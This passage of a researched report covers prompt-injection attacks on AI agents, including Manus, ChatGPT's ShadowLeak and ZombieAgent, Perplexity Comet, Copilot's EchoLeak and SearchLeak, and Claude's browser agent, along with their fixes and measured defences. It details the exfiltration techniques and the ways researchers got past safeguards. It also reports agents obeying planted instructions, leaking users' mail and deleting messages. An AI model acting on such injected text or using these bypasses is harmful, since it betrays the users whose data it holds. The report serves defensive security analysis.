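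All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium severity and gave the researchers some recognition through their bounty programmes, but the other four assigned no severity. Yang and colleagues quote a 2023 statement from OpenAI's public rules that model safety issues are not discrete bugs, which explains the company's general position rather than its decision on this report. Microsoft was not part of the study, but its severity scale lists prompt extraction as "not in scope". 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers models from several companies, offers $100 for a system prompt and $15,000 for a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

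Developers have practical reasons for such exclusions. A bounty works best when each report identifies a defect that an engineer can repair. OpenAI told researchers that it wanted to reward "bug fixes" and could not reward requests for general improvements. If every model can reveal its prompt, a hundred reports may all describe the same known weakness. Among the vendors Piao and colleagues studied, eight excluded flaws without a demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often part of a useful feature and need protections around it.

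Researchers reply that the result matters more than the mechanism. Piao and colleagues describe this view, under which a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. The Next Web likewise argues that a thief can do as much damage with a token stolen through Guan's injection attacks as with one stolen through a conventional flaw. Some of the harm is also easy to prevent. If the maker of the travel planner had kept the mapping key out of the prompt, a leak would not have revealed it.

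The developers' case is therefore reasonable for a rude answer or an exposed prompt that contains no secrets. It is much weaker when an outsider can obtain someone else's data, because there is usually something specific to repair in the software around the model. OpenAI's second bounty, Google's AI bounty and Microsoft's severity scale all cover such theft. The remaining disagreement is mostly over attacks that work too rarely to meet a threshold, and whether developers should tell users about a flaw after fixing it.

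### Manus and a warning that came too late

Manus is an AI agent that can read a user's Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs tested it by sending an email with hidden instructions. Manus warned the user that the message was malicious, but the researchers noticed that it had already tried to follow the instructions, and had stopped only because a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous.

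They therefore looked for an action the mechanism would not recognise in time. After trying several encodings, they wrote a simple test program in a rare, hard-to-read form of JavaScript and put it in the email. Manus tried to decode the text, apparently to display it, and in doing so ran the program on a server before the warning appeared.

A test that checked only for a warning would have passed both emails. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need a log showing whether the code ran before the warning. The researchers proved that an email could run code inside the agent's environment, but TechRadar reports no theft of data. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty, which led to a fix in 2026, and said the attack no longer worked. TechRadar doesn't describe the fix, so Manus might now prevent any code in an email from running, or it might only recognise this encoding.

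### ZombieAgent and the fix it evaded

Radware's attack on ChatGPT began with an earlier flaw that the company named ShadowLeak. Hidden text in an email could make Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent, collect private data from the user's Gmail and send it to an attacker. Radware reported this to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and heard on 3 September that OpenAI had fixed it. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the fix to early August. If both dates are right, about a month passed before Radware knew there was a fix to test.

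In the ShadowLeak attack, the agent added stolen data to a web address and then opened that address. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them, according to Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. The ZombieAgent attack got around this restriction because it did not require ChatGPT to change any address. Radware supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT could spell out private data by opening them in the right order.

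If testers had only resent the original ShadowLeak email, the fix would have appeared to work. To find the gap, they had to look for other ways a link could carry information. Radware also showed that ZombieAgent could plant rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so the theft could continue in later sessions without another email.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. Radware did not explain the fix, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions. This is a stronger control than the first fix because an attacker can no longer simply prepare the links in advance and email them, but it still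 restricts only what the agent can open.

Nobody has shown publicly that criminals used ZombieAgent before the fix. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states that data theft had already occurred, but its summary is labelled as AI-generated. Radware's announcement describes what an attacker could do and documents no victims. Anyone who uses such a monitor to count real attacks should check each entry against the original report.

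## The Comet browser, audited before launch and broken after it

Outsiders seldom know how a developer tested a product before release, so they can't compare that testing with the flaws they find later. Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, is a partial exception. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet in April 2025, three months before launch. Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported a serious flaw sixteen days after launch. Trail of Bits didn't publish its findings until February 2026, in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

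Comet's sidebar has an AI assistant that can read the open page and the browsing history, and can operate the browser much as a person would. It also shares the user's logins, so someone who has signed in to Gmail has given the assistant access to her mail, even if she only wants summaries of news articles. The assistant can also send data out by opening a web address or posting a comment, so Comet meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

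### From a map of the browser to an attack

Trail of Bits began with a threat model that divided Comet into two trust zones, which are groups of components that trust one another. One was the user's computer, including its browser profiles, browsing data and cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. The other was Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions.

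The testers then traced how data crosses between the zones and found that it moves through the assistant's tools, which fetch content from web addresses, control the browser and search the browsing history. A tool call can bring private data from the user's computer to the model or make the browser act on the model's output.

If the office manager from the earlier example asked Comet to summarise a supplier's web page, an instruction planted there could lead the assistant to open her mail, where she is already logged in, and send the messages to the attacker's server as part of a web address. The assistant needs each of these abilities for ordinary work, so the testers could build an attack without breaking into anything.

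They found four techniques for misleading the assistant:

- A page gave instructions on how to summarise it, which the assistant often followed when the user had asked for a summary.
- A page presented its demands as a security measure, such as a check to keep out bots.
- A page imitated the format of system instructions.
- A page imitated a message from the user.

The testers used these techniques, often in combination, to build five exploits. In each, a user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, and her Gmail messages ended up on the attacker's server. In one, the page contained instructions for the assistant to collect the article in several parts. The instructions did not need to mention email, because the address of one part redirected the browser to Gmail and the assistant copied the inbox as if it belonged to the article.

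Another exploit used two pages. The first contained a false user message that sent the assistant to the second page and claimed that the user had authorised that site to receive personal information. The second page contained a request for the user's mail.

The exact wording of an attack can determine whether it works. One exploit used a threatening fake system message, and it worked only because the testers had misspelled words in it. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and ignored it. A developer who had tested only the corrected version would have wrongly concluded that the assistant could resist the attack.

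### Five recommendations

Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the audit for any company adding AI to a product:

1. Make a threat model that covers AI-specific risks from the first day, and map trust boundaries and data flows before release.
2. Separate system instructions, user input and outside content, and apply different rules to each.
3. Build a library of injection techniques, including attacks in several steps, and run it against the system regularly.
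4. Give the agent only the permissions it needs for its main job, then check what it can actually reach.
5. Validate, clean and monitor what goes into the model, as with any other untrusted input.

Blocking the five test pages would satisfy none of these. Separating outside content from instructions and cutting permissions both require design changes, and cutting permissions protects the user even when the model follows injected instructions.

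For Perplexity's response to the findings, Trail of Bits refers readers to the company's own publications. It reports no retest of the fixes.

### What Brave found

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. At the time, Brave was developing its own browsing agent and examining other companies' agents for comparison. Brave engineer Artem Chaikin found that Comet would follow instructions in a comment on Reddit, where anyone can post.

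*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes the attack. The comment's text was hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user only opened the page and clicked the button for a summary. The assistant then went to her Perplexity account page and copied her email address. It started a new login to the account, which made Perplexity email her a one-time password. The assistant opened Gmail, read the password, and posted it with the address as a reply to the attacker's comment. With both, the attacker could take over her account.

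Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. The policy gave no protection here because the assistant visited each site logged in as the user.

Brave's account gives these dates:

- 25 July 2025: Brave discovers the flaw and reports it to Perplexity.
- 27 July: Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and introduces a first fix.
- 28 July: Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details.
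- 11 August: Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish.
- 13 August: Brave's final test suggests that Perplexity has patched the flaw.
- 20 August: Brave publishes.

Brave later added a note to the post, saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack and that Brave had reported it again. The note doesn't describe the attack that still worked. PPC Land quotes a statement from Perplexity's head of communications, without giving its date, that "This vulnerability is fixed." Both claims could be true if Perplexity had blocked the attack in the original report but not its variants.

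Brave stood to gain if people lost confidence in Comet, which is a reason to treat its broader warnings with caution. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days, so the main finding doesn't depend only on Brave's account. Brave published no evidence for its later note, so readers have only its word for that claim.

### Why the audit did not prevent it

Trail of Bits quotes Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, as saying the audit "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". But in July a web page could still make the assistant open Gmail and send out what it found there. There are at least three possible explanations.

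Perplexity may have fixed only the particular examples in the audit. A filter that recognised the false security checks and false system messages would have stopped the audit's pages, and Polley could sincerely have called those gaps closed. Brave's diagnosis supports this explanation. According to Chaikin and Sahib, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions, and the audit's second recommendation was to separate the two. Chaikin and Sahib inferred this cause from the browser's behaviour because they could not inspect its source code. The incomplete fix of 27 July also suggests a narrow repair, but it is weak evidence about the repairs made in spring.

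Alternatively, Perplexity may have closed the gaps and reopened them later. It had about three months before launch to change the tools, the system prompt or the model, and any such change could have weakened a defence. Neither account gives version numbers or a history of changes, so nobody outside the two companies can test this explanation.

Brave may also have used a path that the fixes didn't cover. The audit's published exploits all used pages under the attacker's control and sent the mail to the attacker's server. Brave's attack started from a comment on a well-known site and sent the data out in a public reply on the same site. If Perplexity had blocked unfamiliar destinations, it would have stopped the audit's exploits but not Brave's.

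The public record shows that the two attacks began and ended differently, but in both April and July a request for a summary led the assistant to a mailbox that it didn't need for the summary. Removing the assistant's access to other sites during summaries would have stopped both attacks, so Perplexity evidently had not done this by 25 July, or had undone it. To decide between the explanations, an outsider would need a dated description of each fix, the version of Comet that each party tested, and the result of a retest before launch.

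### More ways in

Other researchers soon found that attackers could give the assistant instructions without writing them on a page. Gispan (2025), in *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, describes an attack by the security firm LayerX that needed only a link. The assistant treated part of the link's address as an instruction. It then searched its memory and connected services, such as Gmail and the calendar, and sent the results to the attacker. Comet had checks against exfiltration, but LayerX evaded them by having the assistant encode the data first.

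LayerX reported this on 27 and 28 August. According to PPC Land, Perplexity allegedly replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the reports as not applicable. Another firm, ActiveFence, reported that hidden prompts could make Comet show phishing links. According to an update to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), Perplexity raised its classification of that flaw after the initial disclosure. If LayerX's account is right, Perplexity underrated reports from two firms within weeks.

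*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that hides instructions in images. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Brave put faint blue text on a yellow background, which people could hardly see but the software could read, and the assistant followed it. A filter that checked only the text of the page would have missed the instruction. Brave reported this flaw on 1 October, Perplexity made Comet free for everyone on 2 October, and Brave published the flaw on 21 October.

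### How Perplexity tries to detect injections

On 22 October, Perplexity's security team published *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet*. According to PPC Land, the team acknowledged that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry". Tech Defused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing* reports that when the company later released a detector called BrowseSafe, it described three layers of protection on top of ordinary browser security: scanning outside content, limiting tools' permissions by default and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

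*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which Polley co-wrote, explains how the scanning works. Developers first mark every tool that could return text from outside, including tools that read mail, calendars and uploaded files. When a marked tool returns something, the software takes the raw content and discards any model-written summary, since an attacker may have influenced it. The software splits long content into pieces, and a classifier checks them in parallel while the main model plans its next step. If the classifier flags any piece, the software withholds the whole result and gives the main model a notice that explains the block without repeating the attack.

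Detecting injected instructions reliably is hard because ordinary web pages are full of instructions, such as button labels and help text. In tests of more than twenty detection models, average accuracy was 90% on pages with no harmless elements that resembled an attack and 81% on pages with three. The models were also better at finding attacks in hidden parts of a page than attacks worked into its visible text.

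The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* gives BrowseSafe a detection rate of 91%. That figure matches the balanced accuracy in the BrowseSafe paper, which averages the share of attacks caught with the share of harmless pages let through. BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of attacks and missed about one in six, with the threshold set to produce false alarms on about 1% of harmless pages. If each attempt had the same independent chance of being caught, an attacker who tried ten different pages would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one past the detector (1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). The main model might still ignore the instruction on that page.

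An attacker can improve those odds by choosing an unusual place for the text. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the detector without examples of certain placements and then tested it on those placements, its F1 score was 0.788, compared with 0.905 in the standard test. The F1 score falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The detector did much better on unfamiliar websites and types of attack. The paper does not cover attacks through images, which Brave had made public the month before.

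### A calendar invitation that opened local files

On the day Perplexity published its October post, it received another report, from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity had put instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to handle the invitation, the assistant opened files on her computer and sent their contents to the attacker, while giving her the reply she expected. Zenity (2026) also describes an attack through the password manager 1Password that could steal single passwords or the whole account. 1Password said the root cause was how Comet carries out actions.

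In some runs, Comet showed safety warnings, but only after the data had left, according to Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser accepting a meeting or handing your local files to an attacker*. Salt Labs found the same weakness in Manus. Zenity Labs found that Comet showed no warning during another version of the attack, which ran in the background.

Perplexity rated the flaw as critical and decided to use code to block the agent's access to local files. This took two attempts, according to a copy of Zenity's timeline on the MalwareTips forum, *PerplexedBrowser*. Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026 and asked Zenity to confirm it. Four days later, Zenity reported that the original attack no longer worked, but the agent could still reach the files through an address written in a different form. Zenity extended its publication deadline from 90 to 120 days. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11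 February, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked.

The repair took 114 days from the first report, while Brave had believed the flaw it found was patched after 19 days. The repair is also stronger, because the block doesn't depend on the model. The gap in the January version was an ordinary programming mistake. The repair follows the principle of least privilege, one of the recommendations Trail of Bits published that same month. The firm's published summary of its threat model lists browser profiles, cookies and browsing data on the user's computer, but doesn't mention the user's other files.

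Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, called the attack an inherent vulnerability of agents and said, "This is not a bug." His description fits the model's tendency to follow planted text, but Perplexity chose to allow access to local files and could reverse that choice.

In August 2026, Bargury showed at the Black Hat security conference how an invitation could take over a PC through Comet in about five seconds. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, the attack relied on Comet's ability to read and write local files, a flaw Perplexity had since fixed. Zenity also found flaws in browser agents from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the five companies, only Google patched everything Zenity reported. The others said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, didn't consider them worth fixing or had seen them before. SC Media doesn't say which of these answers came from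 Perplexity.

### Attacks from live websites

Perplexity's researchers returned to detecting attacks in October 2026 with a larger collection, mostly from real websites. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with pages that a deployed browser agent had read over the previous year. A classifier and keyword rules picked out about 1.09 million distinct suspicious pages. Three models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept those with at least four of six votes, leaving 58,036. People are therefore planting instructions for agents on live sites, although the paper doesn't show how many of those instructions worked on real users' agents.

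The researchers tested seven general-purpose models as agents in a sealed environment with invented private data. The injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks when the researchers used them as found. The researchers then ran adaptive attacks of up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, one model analyzed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection. The success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five.

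These figures measure the gap that ZombieAgent exposed between resisting a known attack and resisting a revised one, but they don't measure Comet itself, which surrounds its model with other defences. The harm also depends on the attacker's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, adaptive attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks when the goal was only to alter the agent's answer, but on 8% when the agent had to change something, such as a file or a message.

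Chen and colleagues also asked fifteen models to classify pages as safe or malicious, and separately to carry out a task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had recognised the attack in the classification test. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that recognises attacks will refuse them, which is a reason to run a separate detector before the agent acts.

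The researchers trained two small detectors for this purpose. One reads screenshots, the route missing from the 2025 paper. It achieved an F1 score of 93 out of 100 and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless pages.

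## Microsoft 365 Copilot and a data leak triggered by one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, also used a detector to screen outside text, with further safeguards in case the detector missed something. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, reported that an attacker could use a single email to get past all of these defenses and steal a firm's private data. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

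*EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Reddy and Gujral had no part in finding the flaw and worked entirely from published information. The account of the attack below comes mainly from Aim Labs' own report, by Itay Ravia.

### How an outside email reached the model

A language model doesn't contain a particular firm's mail or documents, so when an employee asks Copilot a question, the software first searches her mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It adds the relevant passages to her question, and the model writes an answer from the combined text. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot can retrieve only what the employee already has permission to open, and outsiders can't ask it questions. But anyone can send her an email, which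 then becomes part of the material Copilot searches.

The attacker's email also has to turn up in the search. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with sections on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated its instructions in each section. Aim Labs didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but in its test Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

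Suppose the office manager from the earlier example asks Copilot about parental leave. Copilot finds the firm's leave policy and a section of the stranger's email, and the model reads both. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because she doesn't have to click anything or mention the email. She only has to ask a question that leads Copilot to find it.

The email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information it had been given and put it into a web address in its answer. That information could include passages from internal documents or anything she had told Copilot earlier in the conversation.

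### Four safeguards and how each failed

Microsoft's classifier was supposed to stop injected text before it reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an assistant, so the email read like ordinary office mail. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real injections for training such classifiers.

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the attack had to get data out through a web address in the answer. Copilot filtered out links to outside sites to prevent this. Its answers were written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that allows several ways of writing a link. The filter recognised the usual one, in which the address comes directly after the link's text, but missed versions that put the address elsewhere in the answer. Aim Labs now had an attack that worked if the user clicked the link.

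An image made the click unnecessary, as in the mail assistant example, and the filter missed image addresses written in the same unusual way.

Copilot's content security policy, a list of places from which the browser may load material, still blocked the request because the attacker's server wasn't on the list. Most of the approved services were Microsoft's own, and Aim Labs searched the list for one that would contact the server for the browser. A SharePoint function would do so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service didn't require an invitation. The browser sent the image request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

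Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer, which could have alerted the user. The email included a request that its recipient not refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the citations. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

### Why separate tests could miss it

Each safeguard worked against the attack its designers probably had in mind. The classifier would have flagged an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions. The filter removed ordinary outside links, and the browser blocked images from unknown servers. A tester who checked each safeguard separately with standard examples could have passed all three.

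None of the gaps leaked data alone, either. An outsider could exploit the gap in the link filter only by influencing Copilot's answers, and the Teams service could leak data only if someone made Copilot write a web address containing private data. To find EchoLeak, a reviewer had to follow one email through the whole system, as Microsoft's red team did in its own combined attacks.

The individual safeguards were still partly at fault. Standard Markdown allows a link's address to be written separately from its text, so overlooking such links was an ordinary programming mistake. An allowlist also offers little protection if an approved service will contact any address it receives. The next section covers Anthropic's Claude Cowork, where an allowlist failed too.

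Aim Labs saw a deeper problem, which it called an "LLM scope violation". Text from outside the firm had caused the model to use internal data without the user's consent. The classifier checked the email's wording, and the link filter and content policy checked web addresses, but none of them checked whether a stranger's email should affect what Copilot did with internal documents.

### Severity and the long repair

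Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) was 7.5. In the record published by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, both assessments have the same subscore, 3.9, for how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. The overall scores differ because Microsoft judged that the damage would spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the NVD score includes neither effect.

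On 14 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the flaw. Microsoft told reporters that no customers had been affected, according to The Decoder, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. Microsoft was well placed to check, since stolen text would have passed through its Teams service, but outsiders can't repeat that check. Aim Labs knew of no setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything.

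Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a repair. He said the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found more problems in May. The Decoder reports that Microsoft released the April fix, but TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the new problems led Microsoft to delay it. TechSpot adds that Microsoft's early attempts to block the attack's routes failed.

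A narrow fix would probably not have been enough, because Aim Labs had found several link formats that the filter missed and two approved services that would pass data on. If Microsoft had blocked only the combination used in the main demonstration, an attacker could have tried another.

### Testing the case study's defences

EchoLeak has no known victims, and researchers had demonstrated similar data thefts before. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In their case study, published in the AAAI Symposium Series in November 2025, Reddy and Gujral overstate how much it differs from those attacks by calling it the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a released product. Aim Labs claims more narrowly that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or could steal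 only limited data.

The case study includes a chart of which defences would stop which steps of the attack. One passage refers to "our tests", but Reddy and Gujral state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the chart contains predictions. Checking their main proposals against Aim Labs' account gives these results:

| Proposed defence | Would it have broken the chain? |
|---|---|
| Label outside text and tell the model not to obey it | Possibly. The model might still follow the text. |
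| Keep outside email out of answers about internal matters | Yes, unless the attacker wrote from a colleague's account. |
| Remove outside web addresses from incoming mail | Yes for the original email, because the model needed the attacker's address. An attacker might disguise the address. |
| Permit only safe formatting in answers | Yes, if the rules exclude images and outside links in every notation. |
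| Restrict links and images to approved sites | Only if the list excludes services that fetch other addresses. |
| Load images only from addresses the developer has signed | It would stop the automatic leak, provided the software never signs addresses written by the model. A link could still leak data if the user clicked it. |
| Ask the user before contacting an outside site | Possibly, if the request shows the final destination. |
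| Monitor outgoing data | Only if the monitor blocks the request before the data leaves. |

The chart is too optimistic in marking a strict content policy as a defence against the Teams loophole. Reddy and Gujral recommend approving only the developer's own sites that the product needs, but Microsoft owns Teams, so it could follow that advice and leave the loophole open. Asking the user has a related weakness, since their example request names the attacker's site, but in EchoLeak the browser contacted a Microsoft address.

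Keeping outside email away from internal documents is the strongest proposal because it would work even if the model followed every instruction in its input. The rule would also have to cover earlier messages in the conversation, since EchoLeak could steal those too. A salesperson could then no longer ask Copilot to compare a customer's email with the firm's price list unless she explicitly allowed it to use both. Microsoft offers optional controls that keep outside or sensitive mail out of Copilot, but SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* warns that they may make the assistant less useful.

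### Microsoft's layered defence

In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) described how it defends its products against indirect injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers guarantees, but it considers the deterministic detection of injections an unsolved research problem.

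When designing a product, developers write system prompts that make injection harder. They can also use Spotlighting, which changes outside text so that the model can recognise it. The software may put random markers around the text, insert a special character between its words or encode the whole passage. While the product is running, a classifier called Prompt Shields checks for injections. All these measures are probabilistic, so none is certain to stop an injection.

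Microsoft therefore also tries to limit the harm from an injection that succeeds. Customers can restrict which files Copilot may use, and Microsoft blocks known ways of getting data out. Some actions require the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to send it.

EchoLeak shows that a deterministic defence guarantees only what its developers programmed it to do. Copilot's filter would have stopped data from leaking through links if it had removed every outside link, but it removed only the ones it recognised. The browser correctly enforced its list of approved sites, but the data still left through Teams, which was on the list.

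Microsoft is researching a defence called FIDES that would more directly address the problem Aim Labs diagnosed. It uses information-flow control, in which the software tracks where data came from and fixed rules limit what untrusted data can influence. Another guidance page, Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, recommends combining several defences but warns that extra layers can slow a product down and sometimes block legitimate actions.

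The July account also says that when someone reports a flaw, Microsoft looks for variants and protects against the general class. After researcher Johann Rehberger reported that injected images could leak data, the company blocked that technique and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot tested that approach the following year.

### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026 by the data security vendor Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a firm's mail, calendars and files. The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft site, which security filters were unlikely to block. The attack worked only if the victim clicked the link.

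The link's address included a search query field. Copilot treated the text in that field as instructions, so the attacker could write a request in the victim's place. Varonis had already found this weakness in the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt, and was surprised to find it in the business version too. LayerX had used a similar link against Comet in 2025.

In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email into an image address. Subject lines can be valuable because they may contain login codes. Microsoft had a safeguard that made the browser display image markup as plain text, but the software applied it only after Copilot had finished the answer. Copilot shows its answers as it writes them, so the browser had already requested the image.

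The content policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it contacted the attacker's server and delivered the title.

The recurring weakness was therefore the route by which data left. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser contacted an approved Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker. The content policy that Aim Labs published in June 2025 already listed bing.com. Microsoft might have found the second loophole by checking whether each approved service could fetch outside addresses. It either didn't make that check, missed Bing or accepted the risk. Microsoft did not close this variant in time, though its search for variants may have caught others.

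The safeguard that acted too late was a new fault, since EchoLeak's filter had failed because of notation rather than timing. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack also entered through a link, as Reprompt had before it. Varonis, however, compares the flaws with those in web security in general rather than with earlier ones in Copilot. It describes the timing fault and the misuse of Bing as old kinds of web flaw, and injection through a link as the part specific to AI.

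Reddy and Gujral's strongest proposal, keeping outside email out of Copilot, would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's text arrived in place of the user's own request. A defence that only marks retrieved emails and documents as untrusted would also have failed. Varonis recommends making answers safe as the browser displays them and reviewing allowlists for services that fetch user-supplied addresses.

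Microsoft fixed SearchLeak before Varonis published. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists no known exploitation and requires no action from customers. It rates the flaw Critical but scores it only 6.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* attributes the lower score to the required click. The National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 on the assumption that the victim didn't have to do anything, which contradicts Varonis's account. Under Microsoft's 2024 severity scale, an injection that needed a click would have been rated Important rather than Critical, and the advisory doesn't explain the higher rating.

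It is unclear whether Microsoft fixed SearchLeak faster than EchoLeak, because neither Varonis nor the advisory gives the date of the original report. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April, according to OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), but that doesn't show when the company learned of the flaw.

In July 2026, Microsoft added another defense to a preview version of Defender, its security software. Collab365's *Microsoft adds email prompt injection protection to Defender* reports that the new filter isolates emails containing malicious instructions for AI systems before they reach the inbox. The filter could miss an email like EchoLeak's, which Aim Labs had worded as if for a human reader. It also would not stop a SearchLeak link sent through a chat service.

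## Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, where the flaws lay outside the measured model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published attack success rates for its browser agent since August 2025, so outsiders can compare its measurements with the flaws researchers later found. Microsoft gave no figure when it reported that Copilot Cowork resisted injection better than before. Claude in Chrome, originally called Claude for Chrome, is a browser extension that reads pages, clicks and types using the user's logins. Claude Cowork, a different product from Microsoft's, is a desktop agent that works on files in folders the user chooses. Within a year, the success rate Anthropic reported for browser attacks with safeguards on fell from 11.2% to zero for its best models. Over the same period, researchers found ways to misuse both products without relying on the weaknesses Anthropic was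 measuring.

### The published rates

Anthropic first offered the browser agent to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that, across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email posing as a notice from the user's employer called for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's messages without asking. Anthropic ran the tests in autonomous mode, in which the agent seldom asks for approval. Against four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to people, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. The post doesn't state how many attempts the testers made at each case or whether they revised attacks that failed.

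Willison called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. If real attacks worked as often as those in the test, an attacker who sent nine emails could expect one to succeed.

In November, Anthropic reported results from an adaptive attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded without added safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with the newest ones. Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers but warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

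The system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 document describing Anthropic's tests of the model, gave results from a harder browser test. The test had 129 environments, with attacks by professional red-teamers and ten attempts in each. Anthropic ran the models in Cowork's software, first without additional safeguards and then in "auto mode", where detectors called probes check incoming text and a classifier can block the agent's actions.

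| Test | Attempts | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot, 123 cases | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5, adaptive attacker | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026, Opus 4.8, 129 environments | 10 per environment | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, Opus 5, 129 environments | 10 per environment | 3.70% | 0% |

The July figures are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason before answering. Anthropic calls the July browser test adaptive but doesn't explain in its description how the attacks changed between attempts.

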